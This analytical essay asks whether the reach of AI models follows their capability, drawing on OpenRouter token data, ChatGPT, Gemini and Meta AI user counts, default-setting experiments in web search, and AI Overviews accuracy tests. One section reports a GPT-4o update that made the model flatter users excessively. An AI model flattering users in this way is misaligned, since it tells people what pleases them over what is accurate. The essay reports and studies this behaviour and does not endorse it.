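OpenRouter's traffic grew about eighteenfold in the eleven months from September 2025, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*. From about 19 March 2026, Chinese models handled more of it than American models almost every day. Many of the Chinese models were open and cheap, but free Chinese models accounted for only about 10% of traffic. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion of the platform's 172 trillion tokens in the week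 of 5 to 11 October. Claude Opus 5.5, among the most capable models on sale, came eighth with 5 trillion.

*Model Release Exhaustion*, an analysis by the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), suggests that use moved slightly away from the best models. Models scoring within 10% of the leader received an average of 17.5% of tokens in the 13 weeks starting in November 2025 and 14.6% in the 13 weeks ending in May 2026. In August, the six models that handled most of the traffic offered about 77% of the best model's performance at 2.5% of its price. The figures cover only the most popular models on OpenRouter.

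Price was probably one cause of this shift. Use of MiniMax M3.1 Flash, another Chinese model, fell by about 55%, from 13.7 trillion tokens a week to 6.2 trillion, when its free period ended, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜*, a weekly ranking of token use. Its capability presumably didn't change much that week, although some of the earlier use may have come from people trying it out of curiosity. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* reported in June that Amazon, Walmart and several other large companies had also tried to control costs by capping their employees' use of AI or steering them to cheaper models.

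The cheap models don't seem to have displaced the expensive ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly use of closed models from the top four American laboratories rose from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion after DeepSeek released R1, even though their share fell from 64% to 23%. Those shares imply that use of all other models grew more than 200-fold. This fits the limited switching that Lisk found between open and closed models, and suggests that much of the cheap models' growth came from new work.

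Models' shares of spending also differ from their shares of tokens, because a model sold at 2.5% of a rival's price has to process forty times as many tokens to earn the same money. In programming, Anthropic's relatively expensive models accounted for more than 60% of spending on OpenRouter for most of 2025, excluding xAI's models, which were free for part of that time. Buyers pay for capability when the work is valuable enough. But total harm depends on the number of interactions, which tokens measure better than spending does, though only roughly.

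The records fit a capability threshold better than a steady rise in reach with capability. A model that can't do a job gets little use at any price, and among models that can, price, habit and taste explain much of the difference in use. This weakens the ceiling claim, because where buyers are free to choose, a modest model's reach may be limited mainly by the amount of work it can do well enough, and there is a lot of easy work.

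### From tokens to people and harm

Token counts do not measure how many people are affected. Programming requests often contain more than 20,000 prompt tokens, while most other requests are far shorter, so one developer with a coding agent can use more tokens in a day than hundreds of people chatting. Aubakirova and colleagues traced one temporary jump in their data to a single large customer. The average prompt also grew about fourfold from early 2024 to late 2025, so tokens grew faster than interactions.

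The records can also undercount the people who use a model, because a developer whose app has thousands of users may appear as one customer. The developer chose the model, perhaps because it was cheap, but the app's users did not, so for them it counts as placed reach.

OpenRouter also leaves out part of the market, including consumer apps such as ChatGPT and models that firms run on their own computers. OpenAI has never been the most used company on OpenRouter, and JDN thinks this is because OpenAI's customers mostly buy from it directly. If buyers of the best models often buy directly from the developer, OpenRouter's records overstate how dominant cheap models are.

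None of these records measures failures or the harm they caused. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of prompts or answers, so their data can't distinguish a correct translation from one of the same length with harmful errors. The records also can't isolate the effect of capability on reach. A new model may be more capable than the last, but it is also released with publicity, and often with a discount or a place in a popular app.

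## Growth of ChatGPT and Gemini, and changes to the free model

Consumer chatbots reach far more people than the developers' marketplaces do, but their users compare models much less. Someone who opens ChatGPT usually gets whichever model OpenAI has made the default. OpenAI replaces that model every few months, so ChatGPT's history includes several abrupt model changes that can be treated as rough experiments, as well as a long rise in users.

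### User counts and capability scores

The table lists user counts alongside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The ChatGPT counts are OpenAI's own, as collected in ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The counts for Google's Gemini app come from Li's *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what's next* (2026). The scores come from the research group Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and, for the latest model, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

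| Date | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users | Epoch's index (OpenAI model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | – | 125.8 (GPT-4, released in March) |
| December 2024 | 300 million | – | 142.3 (o1) |
| March 2025 | 500 million | – | – |
| May 2025 | – | 400 million | – |
| July–August 2025 | about 700 million | – | 150 (GPT-5) |
| October 2025 | 800 million | – | – |
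| February 2026 | over 900 million | – | – |
| May 2026 | – | 900 million | – |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion | 1 billion | – |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion | – | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The two user columns are not directly comparable, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out. Google counts monthly users and OpenAI counts weekly users, so someone who opens Gemini once a month is in every Google count, while someone who opens ChatGPT once a month is missing from most of OpenAI's.

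Four rows have both a ChatGPT user count and a capability score. Across those rows, the correlation between users and capability is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The correlation between users and the number of months since November 2023 is 0.98. Any two things that rise fairly steadily over the same years will correlate closely, whatever the cause, so the 0.97 is not strong support for the average claim.

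Changes in the index and the audience are more informative than their levels. Between the first two of these rows, the index rose by 16.5 points and ChatGPT's audience tripled. In the second period, the index rose by 7.7 points and the audience grew by a factor of 2.3. In the third, the index rose by 17 points and the audience grew by a factor of 1.7. Each index point therefore corresponded to user growth of about 7% in the first period, 12% in the second and 3% in the third. Saturation may explain part of the final drop, since a product with 700 million users has fewer people left to attract. Still, if capability were the main cause of growth, one would expect a steadier relationship.

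Growth also slowed soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, a big step up in capability, in August 2025. ChatGPT then took about ten months to go from 800 million to a billion weekly users. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), citing a report by The Information, says that ChatGPT reached a billion seven months later than OpenAI had projected, and that growth slowed after a backlash against GPT-5 and as competition grew. The next 200 million took about two months, according to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), which cites OpenAI's head of consumer products, Adam Fry. GPT-6 Astra came out in that period, but OpenAI had also just lifted the limit on free text chats, and students in many countries were going back to school.

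Another problem with using the best model's score is that most of ChatGPT's reach, like most of the traffic on OpenRouter, belongs to less capable models. ITHome's figures for December 2026 give ChatGPT more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom over 100 million, or roughly one in twelve, pay. The rest use the free version, which usually defaults to a faster and cheaper model than the one at the top of the index.

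### Other causes of growth

A chatbot can attract users by being free to try and by offering features that have little to do with how well it reasons. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports that more than 150 million images are generated a day and that 63% of users talk to the app aloud.

The effect of placement is harder to separate from users' choice. Google makes both Gemini and Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, and Gemini can carry out tasks in more than 40 Android apps. Google counts just over 100 million active Gemini users, about a tenth of the total, on iPhones and iPads, where people generally have to install the app themselves. Many of the others also seek out Gemini, on Android or on the web, but Google's figures don't show how many.

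Comparing rivals over the same period controls for the general growth in chatbot use. Between January 2025 and early 2026, ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Apptopia data reported in Fortune (2026). ChatGPT's audience still more than doubled over roughly the same period. Google was improving its models and also building Gemini into more of its products, so the shift in share could equally reflect people choosing a better model or Google putting Gemini in front of more people.

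User counts don't measure how often people use a chatbot. ChatGPT received about a billion prompts a day in December 2024 and 2.5 billion in July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. Weekly users grew about 2.3 times in the same period, so daily prompts per user rose only slightly, from about 3.3 to 3.6. Nearly all the extra volume came from growth in the number of users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the longer people have ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the wider the range of tasks they use it for. If new users start out as light users, they would hold the average down even as established users send more prompts.

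### Meta AI before and after Muse Spark

Meta AI offers a better test, because Meta greatly improved the model in April 2026, when the assistant was already built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which billions of people used. The assistant had passed a billion monthly users by the summer of 2025, according to Storyboard18's *AI boosts Instagram and Facebook ads, driving conversions and growth*. Meta's newest model at that time was Llama 4, which critics widely considered a failure.

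This is close to a counterexample to the ceiling claim. A defender of the claim can object that Llama 4 was weak only compared with its rivals and would have been impressive in 2023. The count may also include many trivial encounters, because Meta puts the assistant in search bars and group chats. But trivial encounters still count for the critics' argument if some of them go slightly wrong.

Meta released the new model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. On Meta's own benchmarks it was competitive with the leading models, though Fortune (2026) noted that Meta had earlier been caught publishing test results that made Llama 4 look better than the version most people used. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, reported that sessions per user of the assistant had grown by a double-digit percentage after the release. By Meta's *Second Quarter 2026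 Results Conference Call* (2026), at the end of July, 60% more people were using the assistant each day.

So capability probably matters even when an assistant's placement already gives it an audience. The best evidence is Li's remark that engagement rose in tests before the launch and kept rising with each new version of the model. Publicity can't explain that pattern. But she gave no numbers for those tests and didn't say whether Meta compared the new model with the old one on similar groups of users. The later 60% has several possible causes, because Meta rebuilt the assistant at the same time, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes new ways to reach it, including private side chats that open from a group conversation.

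Publicity clearly helped the separate Meta AI app, which jumped from 57th to 5th place in Apple's American app store within a day of the launch, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta AI app climbs to No 5 on the App Store* (2026). Downloads that day rose by just 3% on Android. They rose by 87% on American iPhones, but only to about 46,000, which is tiny next to an assistant with a billion monthly users.

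Li told investors in July that Meta's distribution would let it offer useful AI products to its 3.6 billion users "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier". She added that frontier models would open new markets. In its planning, Meta therefore treats capability as a way to gain further uses for AI rather than a condition for reaching people.

A product that people have to set up themselves has had a much smaller audience. Meta launched a personal agent, also called Muse, in the United States and Canada in September 2026. By late October, more than 10 million people had set one up, and about a quarter of them used it on a given day, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs*. The older assistant in the search bar reaches about a hundred times as many people, but the gap will probably narrow because the agent was new and available in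 only two countries.

With a 60% larger daily audience, total harm rises unless harm per user falls by at least 37.5%. It may well have fallen that much, since Muse Spark replaced a much weaker model, but neither earnings call included a failure rate.

### Automatic routing to stronger models

In August 2025, OpenAI changed which model existing ChatGPT users got. Until then, users who wanted a reasoning model had to pick it from a menu, which helps explain the low use that Narayanan pointed out. GPT-5 came with a router that examined each question and sent it to either a reasoning model or a faster, less capable one.

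The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, rose from 7% to 24%. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted these figures from Altman three days after the launch. The change of default increased daily use of reasoning models more within days than a year of availability had.

Other factors complicate the comparison. GPT-5 was new and heavily advertised, so some people will have tried its reasoning mode out of curiosity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that OpenAI also raised the usage limit for its newest reasoning model, though that came after Altman had given his figures. The router malfunctioned at first and sent some questions to the wrong model. But curiosity alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold rise among free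 users.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI switched off the router for free users and subscribers to Go, a $5 plan. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected the reasoning model themselves. OpenAI said in its release note the change was meant "to maximize choice", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

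According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, a source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. If the source is right, a more capable model lowered ChatGPT's reach at the same price and in the same app, whereas the recoupling view would predict an increase.

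The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one anonymous source and includes no figure for the loss. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience, which is consistent with the source's account. But OpenAI may also have made the change to save money, since reasoning models are expensive to run and free users bring in little revenue. If so, the change isn't evidence of what users wanted.

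A defender of recoupling could answer that an answer which takes three minutes is less useful for most everyday questions, however good it is. That seems right, but it changes the claim. Reach would then follow usefulness, with speed and price included, and a quick, mediocre model could have more of it than a slow, excellent one. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew from 800 million in October to more than 900 million in February, while the free version lost its automatic access to stronger reasoning. (GPT-5.2 Instant was newer than the fast model it replaced, so the default may have improved in other respects.)

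The router had also sent messages from people who seemed distressed to models better suited to handling such messages. OpenAI justified ending this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety tests. Whether harm rose or fell depends on how the new default compares with the specialised models on those messages. They are a small part of traffic but include some of the most serious cases, so a lower average failure rate wouldn't show that harm had fallen.

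### GPT-4o withdrawn and restored

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind most ChatGPT conversations, because it had made the model flatter users too much. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. A change in how a model behaves can therefore reach a very large audience without any growth in users, and probably without much change in what the model can do. In the formula for total harm, the failure rate rose while the other terms stayed roughly the same.

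The flattery was obvious enough that people complained, and OpenAI could undo it. Milder flattery might have stayed, and it would have been harder to classify as a failure because people often like a chatbot that agrees with them.

The second GPT-4o episode came in August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Within a week, OpenAI had made GPT-4o available again to all paying users, VentureBeat reported, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI also began working on a warmer personality for GPT-5.

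Many people who wanted GPT-4o back didn't claim it was smarter. Willison quoted a Reddit user who accepted that GPT-5 was built to be stronger at complex reasoning and coding, but relied on GPT-4o for creative work, emotional nuance and role-play, so the benchmarks didn't measure what mattered to that user. The LMArena voters Caoui studied also cared a good deal about style when they wanted practical guidance.

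GPT-4o kept part of its audience after a more capable model replaced it because people liked it, but it is hard to say how large that part was. Complaints on Reddit show how strongly some users preferred GPT-4o, but not what share of the 700 million users did. OpenAI restored the model only for paying customers, so free users couldn't choose it. Some of the anger may also have been about the broken router, which made GPT-5 look worse than it was. Even so, OpenAI reversed a decision about its flagship product within days, which suggests it thought a meaningful number of subscribers might leave.

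The qualities that kept people attached to GPT-4o are related to the ones that caused problems in April. VentureBeat described strong emotional attachments to particular models and warned that restoring those models could reinforce some users' fixations. If warmth attracts users and too much of it harms some of them, reach and failure rate can rise together while capability stays the same.

### GPT-5.6 Luna and the number of errors

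The clearest case for the optimists is a change that OpenAI announced on 6 August 2026 in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. GPT-5.6 Luna became the default model for free and Go users, who also got unlimited text chats and a button for harder questions. In OpenAI's tests on financial, medical and legal prompts that called for factual detail, responses with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier fast model. The reduction was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

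Suppose that the same reduction holds in ordinary use. For every 100 faulty answers that the old model would have given, Luna gives 38. The total number of faulty answers then returns to its old level only if the number of answers grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.62) = 1 / 0.38 ≈ 2.6

ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by about a fifth in the two months or so after the change. If each person asked as many questions as before, the number of faulty answers would still have fallen by 54%. To cancel the improvement, the average user would have had to ask 2.2 times as many questions. Unlimited free chats may lead people to ask more, but probably not that many more in about two months. Reach and capability rose together and, on these assumptions, total harm fell, which counts against the total-harm claim.

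Growth in use could erase this advantage. Daily prompts grew by a factor of 2.5 in about eight months between late 2024 and mid-2025, nearly enough to cancel a 62% reduction in the error rate. ChatGPT now has a billion users, so growing that fast by adding people will be harder, though existing users could still send far more prompts. Over several years, total harm will fall only if OpenAI keeps cutting the error rate faster than use grows.

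All this is based on one test that OpenAI designed and ran. The announcement doesn't include the number of prompts or the underlying error rates. A 62% reduction could mean a fall from 50% of responses to 19%, or from 1% to 0.38%, and with a billion users those would produce very different numbers of faulty answers. The prompts also came from three fields where facts matter a great deal, so the test is weak evidence of how Luna responds to a lonely teenager or to someone who wants agreement with a bad plan.

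The measure depends on the length of the answer. If each statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 statements contains an error 33% of the time, and one with 10 statements 18% of the time. Halving the length would cut the share of faulty responses by 45% without making individual statements more reliable. OpenAI says that the updated Sol gives more focused answers with less unnecessary detail, so shorter answers may explain part of Sol's improvement, and perhaps part of Luna's. Shorter answers spare readers some errors, but people who ask a follow-up question may still see them.

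Counting faulty responses also leaves out severity. A wrong filing date counts the same as a wrong drug dose, and an answer with five errors counts the same as an answer with one. If Luna mostly eliminated small slips, the remaining errors would be worse on average than the old ones. If average severity rose by 50%, use would have to grow by a factor of only about 1.8, instead of 2.6, to cancel the improvement.

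## Experiments on default settings and quality

The effects of quality and placement are hard to separate in the changes that OpenAI and Meta made to their chatbots. The most informative randomised experiment so far concerns web search, where Google handles about 90% of the world's searches. Google says that people use it because it is good and that rivals are only a click away. The US Department of Justice attributes Google's share to contracts that make it the default in browsers and on phones. To find out how much each factor matters, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) got people to switch search engines and recorded what they did next in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*.

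### Paying Google users to try Bing

The researchers recruited Americans in spring 2024 through Prolific, a company that pays people to answer surveys. A total of 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded their searches on their desktop or laptop computers. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who searched often enough, had one usual search engine and kept the extension for two months. At the start, 96% of participants used Google for most of their searches, and nearly all the rest used Microsoft's Bing.

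The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or one of three treatment groups. The table shows Bing's share of each group's searches near the end of the two months, including searches by people who turned down the money.

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | about 1% |
| Active choice | Asked people to pick a default and helped them set it | 2.5% |
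| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to pick a default | 22% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | about 40% |

Only 1.2% of the Google users who were made to choose a search engine picked Bing, so most were not using Google just because switching was a nuisance. But many knew little about Bing. Of those offered $10 to use it for two weeks, 58% switched, and 33% of the switchers kept it when they had to choose again without payment. The only difference between them and the active-choice group was that they had used Bing for two weeks. Of those who stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

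In the default-change group, 81% took the $10. The payment covered only the first two days, but Bing still had 66% of their searches after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months, down from 100% at the start. Of those still using Bing at the end, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. They probably knew how to switch, because the researchers had recently shown them how to change the setting. Some people had therefore come to choose the new default, while others kept it through inattention.

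The gap between 40% and 22% in the table slightly overstates the effect of leaving people alone, because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one. Among people who accepted their offer and met its conditions, the switch-bonus group did 35% of its searches on Bing in the last week, compared with 46% for the default-change group.

### Making Bing worse

These treatments changed only which search engine people used, but a further test lowered the quality of Bing's results. For half of the people in the $10 switch-bonus group, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page, so that the best ones came last.

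People with reversed results noticed anyway, and their clicks on the top result fell from about 24% of searches to 8%. Participants also compared the two search engines overall on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). After two weeks, Bing's rating had risen by 0.54 points among people with the normal version and by only 0.16 among those with reversed results. So even the reversed version was slightly better overall than people had expected Bing to be.

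The effect on use was much less clear. Reversing the results lowered Bing's share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 2, so quality may have had almost no effect on whether people stayed, or a moderate one. The test was also fairly mild because users could still scroll down to the good results, whereas a chatbot that invents an answer usually doesn't provide a better one alongside it.

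Allcott and colleagues also cite an American court's finding that, according to Google's internal experiments, a significant drop in search quality would cost the company little revenue. This is weaker evidence about reach, because Google could lose some users without losing much revenue.

### The share that stays with any default

The researchers used the results to build a model of what would happen if defaults changed for everyone. In the model, a fraction φ of users never reconsider their default. The others eventually pay attention and choose. Switching costs came out at less than a cent, so they can be ignored here, and the default's market share is

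share = φ + (1 − φ) × S

where S is the fraction of attentive users who would choose the default product after trying it. The estimate of φ is 34%, with a confidence interval from 20% to 41%.

If Bing became the default in Google's Chrome browser, about 34% of users would keep it through inattention, and about 18% of the rest would choose it after trying it. Its share in Chrome would rise from about 1% to about 46%. Bing is already the default in Microsoft's Edge browser, so its share across both browsers would rise by 39 points, to about half the market. Users would lose an average of $73 each a year, because many inattentive people would be stuck with a search engine they like much less. This figure measures worse service rather than harm from failures. It assumes a cap on how strongly people can prefer Google, and a looser cap raises the loss to $110.

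Quality still explains most of Google's lead. In the model, Google's share would fall from 89% to 76% if everyone paid attention and knew how good both products were. This supports the average claim if users' preferences are a fair guide to capability. A default has little effect on market shares when it matches most people's preferences, but it can have a very large one when it goes against them.

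The ceiling claim holds up less well. If S is zero, meaning nobody who thought about it would choose the product, 34% of users still stay with it because it is the default. For a product with a billion users, that is 340 million people. In the earlier invented example, the weak assistant needed only 40 million users to do as much harm as its stronger rival.

But the model assumes that people are equally inattentive however bad the product is. The experiment didn't test that, because many Google users found Bing tolerable. An offer of just $1 for two weeks was enough to raise Bing's share to 31%. A default that failed every day would presumably make some people look for the settings menu, but nobody knows how many.

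### When use improves the product

Reach can raise quality directly, and not only by paying for better models. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, models search engines that improve as more people use them. In his model, becoming the default raises a search engine's share by

σ / (2(t − η))

if the amount of advertising stays the same. Here σ is the cost of switching, t is the strength of people's differing tastes, and η is how much quality improves with use. Suppose σ is 0.1 and t is 1. Without any learning from users, the default is worth 5 percentage points. With η at 0.8, it is worth 25, because each person who stays makes the product better for the next.

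Allcott and colleagues found little learning of this kind in Bing's records. They estimate that giving Bing all of Google's search and click data would raise the share of Bing searches in which people click the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it requires strong assumptions.

### Choice screens and the Google ruling

European regulators have tried choice screens, menus from which people pick a search engine or browser instead of being given one. This is similar to the active-choice treatment, but on a much larger scale. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, compared three attempts to weaken Google's default position. Google's share fell by less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area and by more than 10 points in Russia and Turkey.

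An earlier draft, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023), describes how the attempts differed. In Europe, the menu appeared only when someone set up a new Android device. Russia offered a menu to all Android users, and it included Yandex, a well-known Russian search engine. Instead of offering users a menu, Turkey changed Google's contracts so that phone makers could negotiate with other companies over the default. A menu seems to have little effect unless many people see it and it includes a rival they already know. This fits the finding that Google users rarely picked Bing before they had tried it.

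Choice screens for browsers seem to have had a far greater effect in percentage terms. The European Union has required them on phones since March 2024. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared the change in daily use of Firefox there with the change in 43 other countries. From 15 months after the rule began, use in the EU was 113% higher on iPhones and iPads than it would otherwise have been, and 12% higher on Android. The difference may be partly because Apple showed the screen to existing users, while Google showed it mainly on new devices. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, adds that Firefox already had many more users on Android, so the same number of new users produced a smaller percentage increase. Mozilla also supplied the data and employs two of the researchers.

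The 113% is consistent with the 1.2% in the Bing experiment. Active choice nearly tripled Bing's share among Google users, from 0.7% to 1.9%, but barely changed Google's. Akesson and colleagues had data only for Firefox, so they couldn't measure how much the default browsers lost.

In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search. Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* (2024) reports his finding that Google's $26 billion in payments for default positions had effectively blocked its competitors. The payments alone suggest that Google expected defaults to bring it a lot of use, or at least to stop that use from going to a rival.

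In Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly*, Geoffrey Manne of the International Center for Law and Economics objects that people go out of their way to use Google, citing its 80% share even on Windows devices, where Bing is the default. His point is fair and consistent with the small effect of active choice. However, Windows users who install Chrome get Google as the default there, so choosing the browser also sets their search engine. Among people who stay with Edge, Google's share is only about 22%, according to estimates by Allcott and colleagues. Some of them may use Edge because they like Bing, but 14% of the Bing users in the experiment switched to Google when asked to choose.

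### Defaults outside search

Defaults also affect choices outside search. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with about 74,000 participants, on choices such as pension saving and organ donation. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. In yes-or-no decisions, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of about 27 percentage points.

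Defaults clearly worked in 46 of the 58 datasets, had no clear effect in ten and backfired in two. Their effect was stronger in consumer decisions, and when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. An AI feature that comes with a new phone meets all of these conditions, but none of the datasets shows that the average effect of 27 points would apply to it.

Time pressure also seems to matter. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. People usually spend only a few seconds deciding how to look something up or whether to accept a suggested sentence.

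A link's position on a page can also affect whether people click it. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used a browser extension to randomly rearrange Google's results for more than 80 people, over about 57,000 searches. Moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, even though the linked page was the same.

### From search engines to AI features

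The finding about inattention is the most likely to apply to AI features, but its effect depends on what happens when someone ignores the feature. A person who never thinks about the default search engine still uses it for every search, and an AI summary above the results gains reach in the same way. Inattention limits the reach of an assistant that people have to open, such as Copilot in Windows. The 34% is therefore relevant only to AI features that act unless people turn them off. For those features it may be too low, because the people in the experiment had agreed to the change and many users of a built-in feature never did.

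The weak response to quality is a less certain guide to how people will choose AI assistants. Google and Bing are similar products, and the model implies that the median Chrome user would accept $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks. The gap between a poor AI assistant and a good one could be far greater, so attentive users should be more likely to leave a poor one. However, people could see that reversed search results were bad. A chatbot's errors can be harder to notice, and users who miss them have no reason to switch.

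Most participants also used one search engine for nearly all their searches, and only 6.6% did more than a tenth of them outside their default. Using two AI assistants side by side may be more common than using two search engines, in which case the default assistant would get only part of a person's use.

The acceptance rates probably don't hold outside the experiment. People who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10. The participants were also younger and better educated than the average American adult. Adjusting for age, income and education led to similar predictions, but it can't correct for participants' interest in small payments. The experiment also left out phones, where changing a default may be harder.

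No published randomised trial seems to have changed people's default AI assistant and then tracked their use. The closest is a four-week trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, some about personal topics and others about non-personal or open-ended ones. The researchers asked whether they would turn to an AI or a human about personal issues. Using ChatGPT for emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen to use it that way, which resembles what happened when Google users tried Bing. But participants received daily reminders, so the trial doesn't measure how many people would have kept using a default assistant without them.

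The first AI product people use may have a similar effect. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which 71.9% of ChatGPT users said it was the first AI model they had used. These users were much more satisfied with ChatGPT than those who had come from another model. ChatGPT users also rated the interface as more important than the quality of the answers. Habit would explain both results, but the difference in satisfaction could also arise if people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had left before the survey.

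## AI summaries in Google Search

In May 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, short answers written by its Gemini models, above the ordinary results on its search page. The change is comparable to the one in the Bing experiment, but it has since reached billions of people rather than a few hundred paid volunteers. AI Overviews are the best available test of the ceiling claim because both their reach and their accuracy have been reported repeatedly.

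Some early summaries were absurd. One told a man to put glue on his pizza to make the toppings stick, according to Supercar Blondie's *Google responds to study*. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) reports that Google kept the feature but continued to revise the rules for when a summary appears. The company says it withholds summaries on sensitive or dangerous topics and shows them where it is confident of their quality.

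### Reach through placement

AI Overviews had 2 billion monthly users by July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google reaches now billions with AI products for search*, and 2.5 billion in 2026, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) notes that searchers have no control over how the summaries are presented.

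Google's other products allow a rough comparison between the reach a product gets from being placed in front of people and the use it gets when people choose to open it. In July 2025, the Gemini app had 450 million monthly users. AI Mode, a chat interface that people open from the search page, had just over 100 million. All three products use Gemini models, so capability is unlikely to explain why AI Overviews had more than four times the audience of the app and almost 20 times that of AI Mode. Availability explains some of the gap with AI Mode, whose users were all in the United States and India. Google expanded AI Mode worldwide that October, and Pichai (2026) said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that it had passed a billion monthly users by July 2026. By then Google had combined it with AI Overviews in a single search experience, so that figure doesn't show how many people chose to open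 AI Mode.

Whether AI Overviews refute the ceiling claim depends on how weak they were. Google could probably have offered better ones. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests that the search page was using Flash, a less capable version of Gemini 3, in early 2026. The New York Times, quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, described Gemini 2 and later Gemini 3 as answering the most complex questions, so cheaper models may have handled the rest. Cost matters a great deal at this volume. Google's chief executive told investors in Pichai (2026), *Q1 2026 earnings call*, that the company had cut the cost of its core AI responses in search by more than 30% since the upgrade to Gemini 3.

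So a system can reach more people than any chatbot without being among the most capable of its time. This refutes the ceiling claim if "weak" means weak compared with the best current models. If "weak" is measured against a fixed standard, the case is as unclear as it was for Llama 4, and nobody knows how long Google could have kept a much worse model above its search results.

The law might also limit how often Google shows AI summaries. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). If such rulings become common, Google will have a reason to show fewer summaries, at least on subjects where a mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

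### The Oumi accuracy test

Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested the summaries at the request of the New York Times. Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi ran Google searches in October 2025 and February 2026 using questions from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 hard factual questions compiled by OpenAI. One AI model compared each summary with the answer key. Another checked whether the passages the summary linked to supported its claims.

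The summaries answered 85% of the questions correctly in October, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Each round consisted of 4,326 searches, according to Futurism's *Good Enough*. The February result is based on only 1,609 of them, because Oumi left out searches that produced no summary and summaries whose links it couldn't trace to a particular passage.

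The two rounds may therefore have covered somewhat different questions. Webb also compares 158 questions for which Oumi obtained usable summaries both times. On those, wrong answers fell from about 17 (11%) to about 9 (6%). In so small a sample, the drop could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the main result.

The press also reported that the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links rose from 37% to 56%. Webb's figures show that these are percentages of all answers to the 158 matched questions, including incorrect ones. Among correct answers alone, the shares are about 42% and 60%. Such a large rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the standard for support is strict. An answer counts as unsupported if any claim in it lacks support, even a side remark, while Oumi checked correctness only for the question asked.

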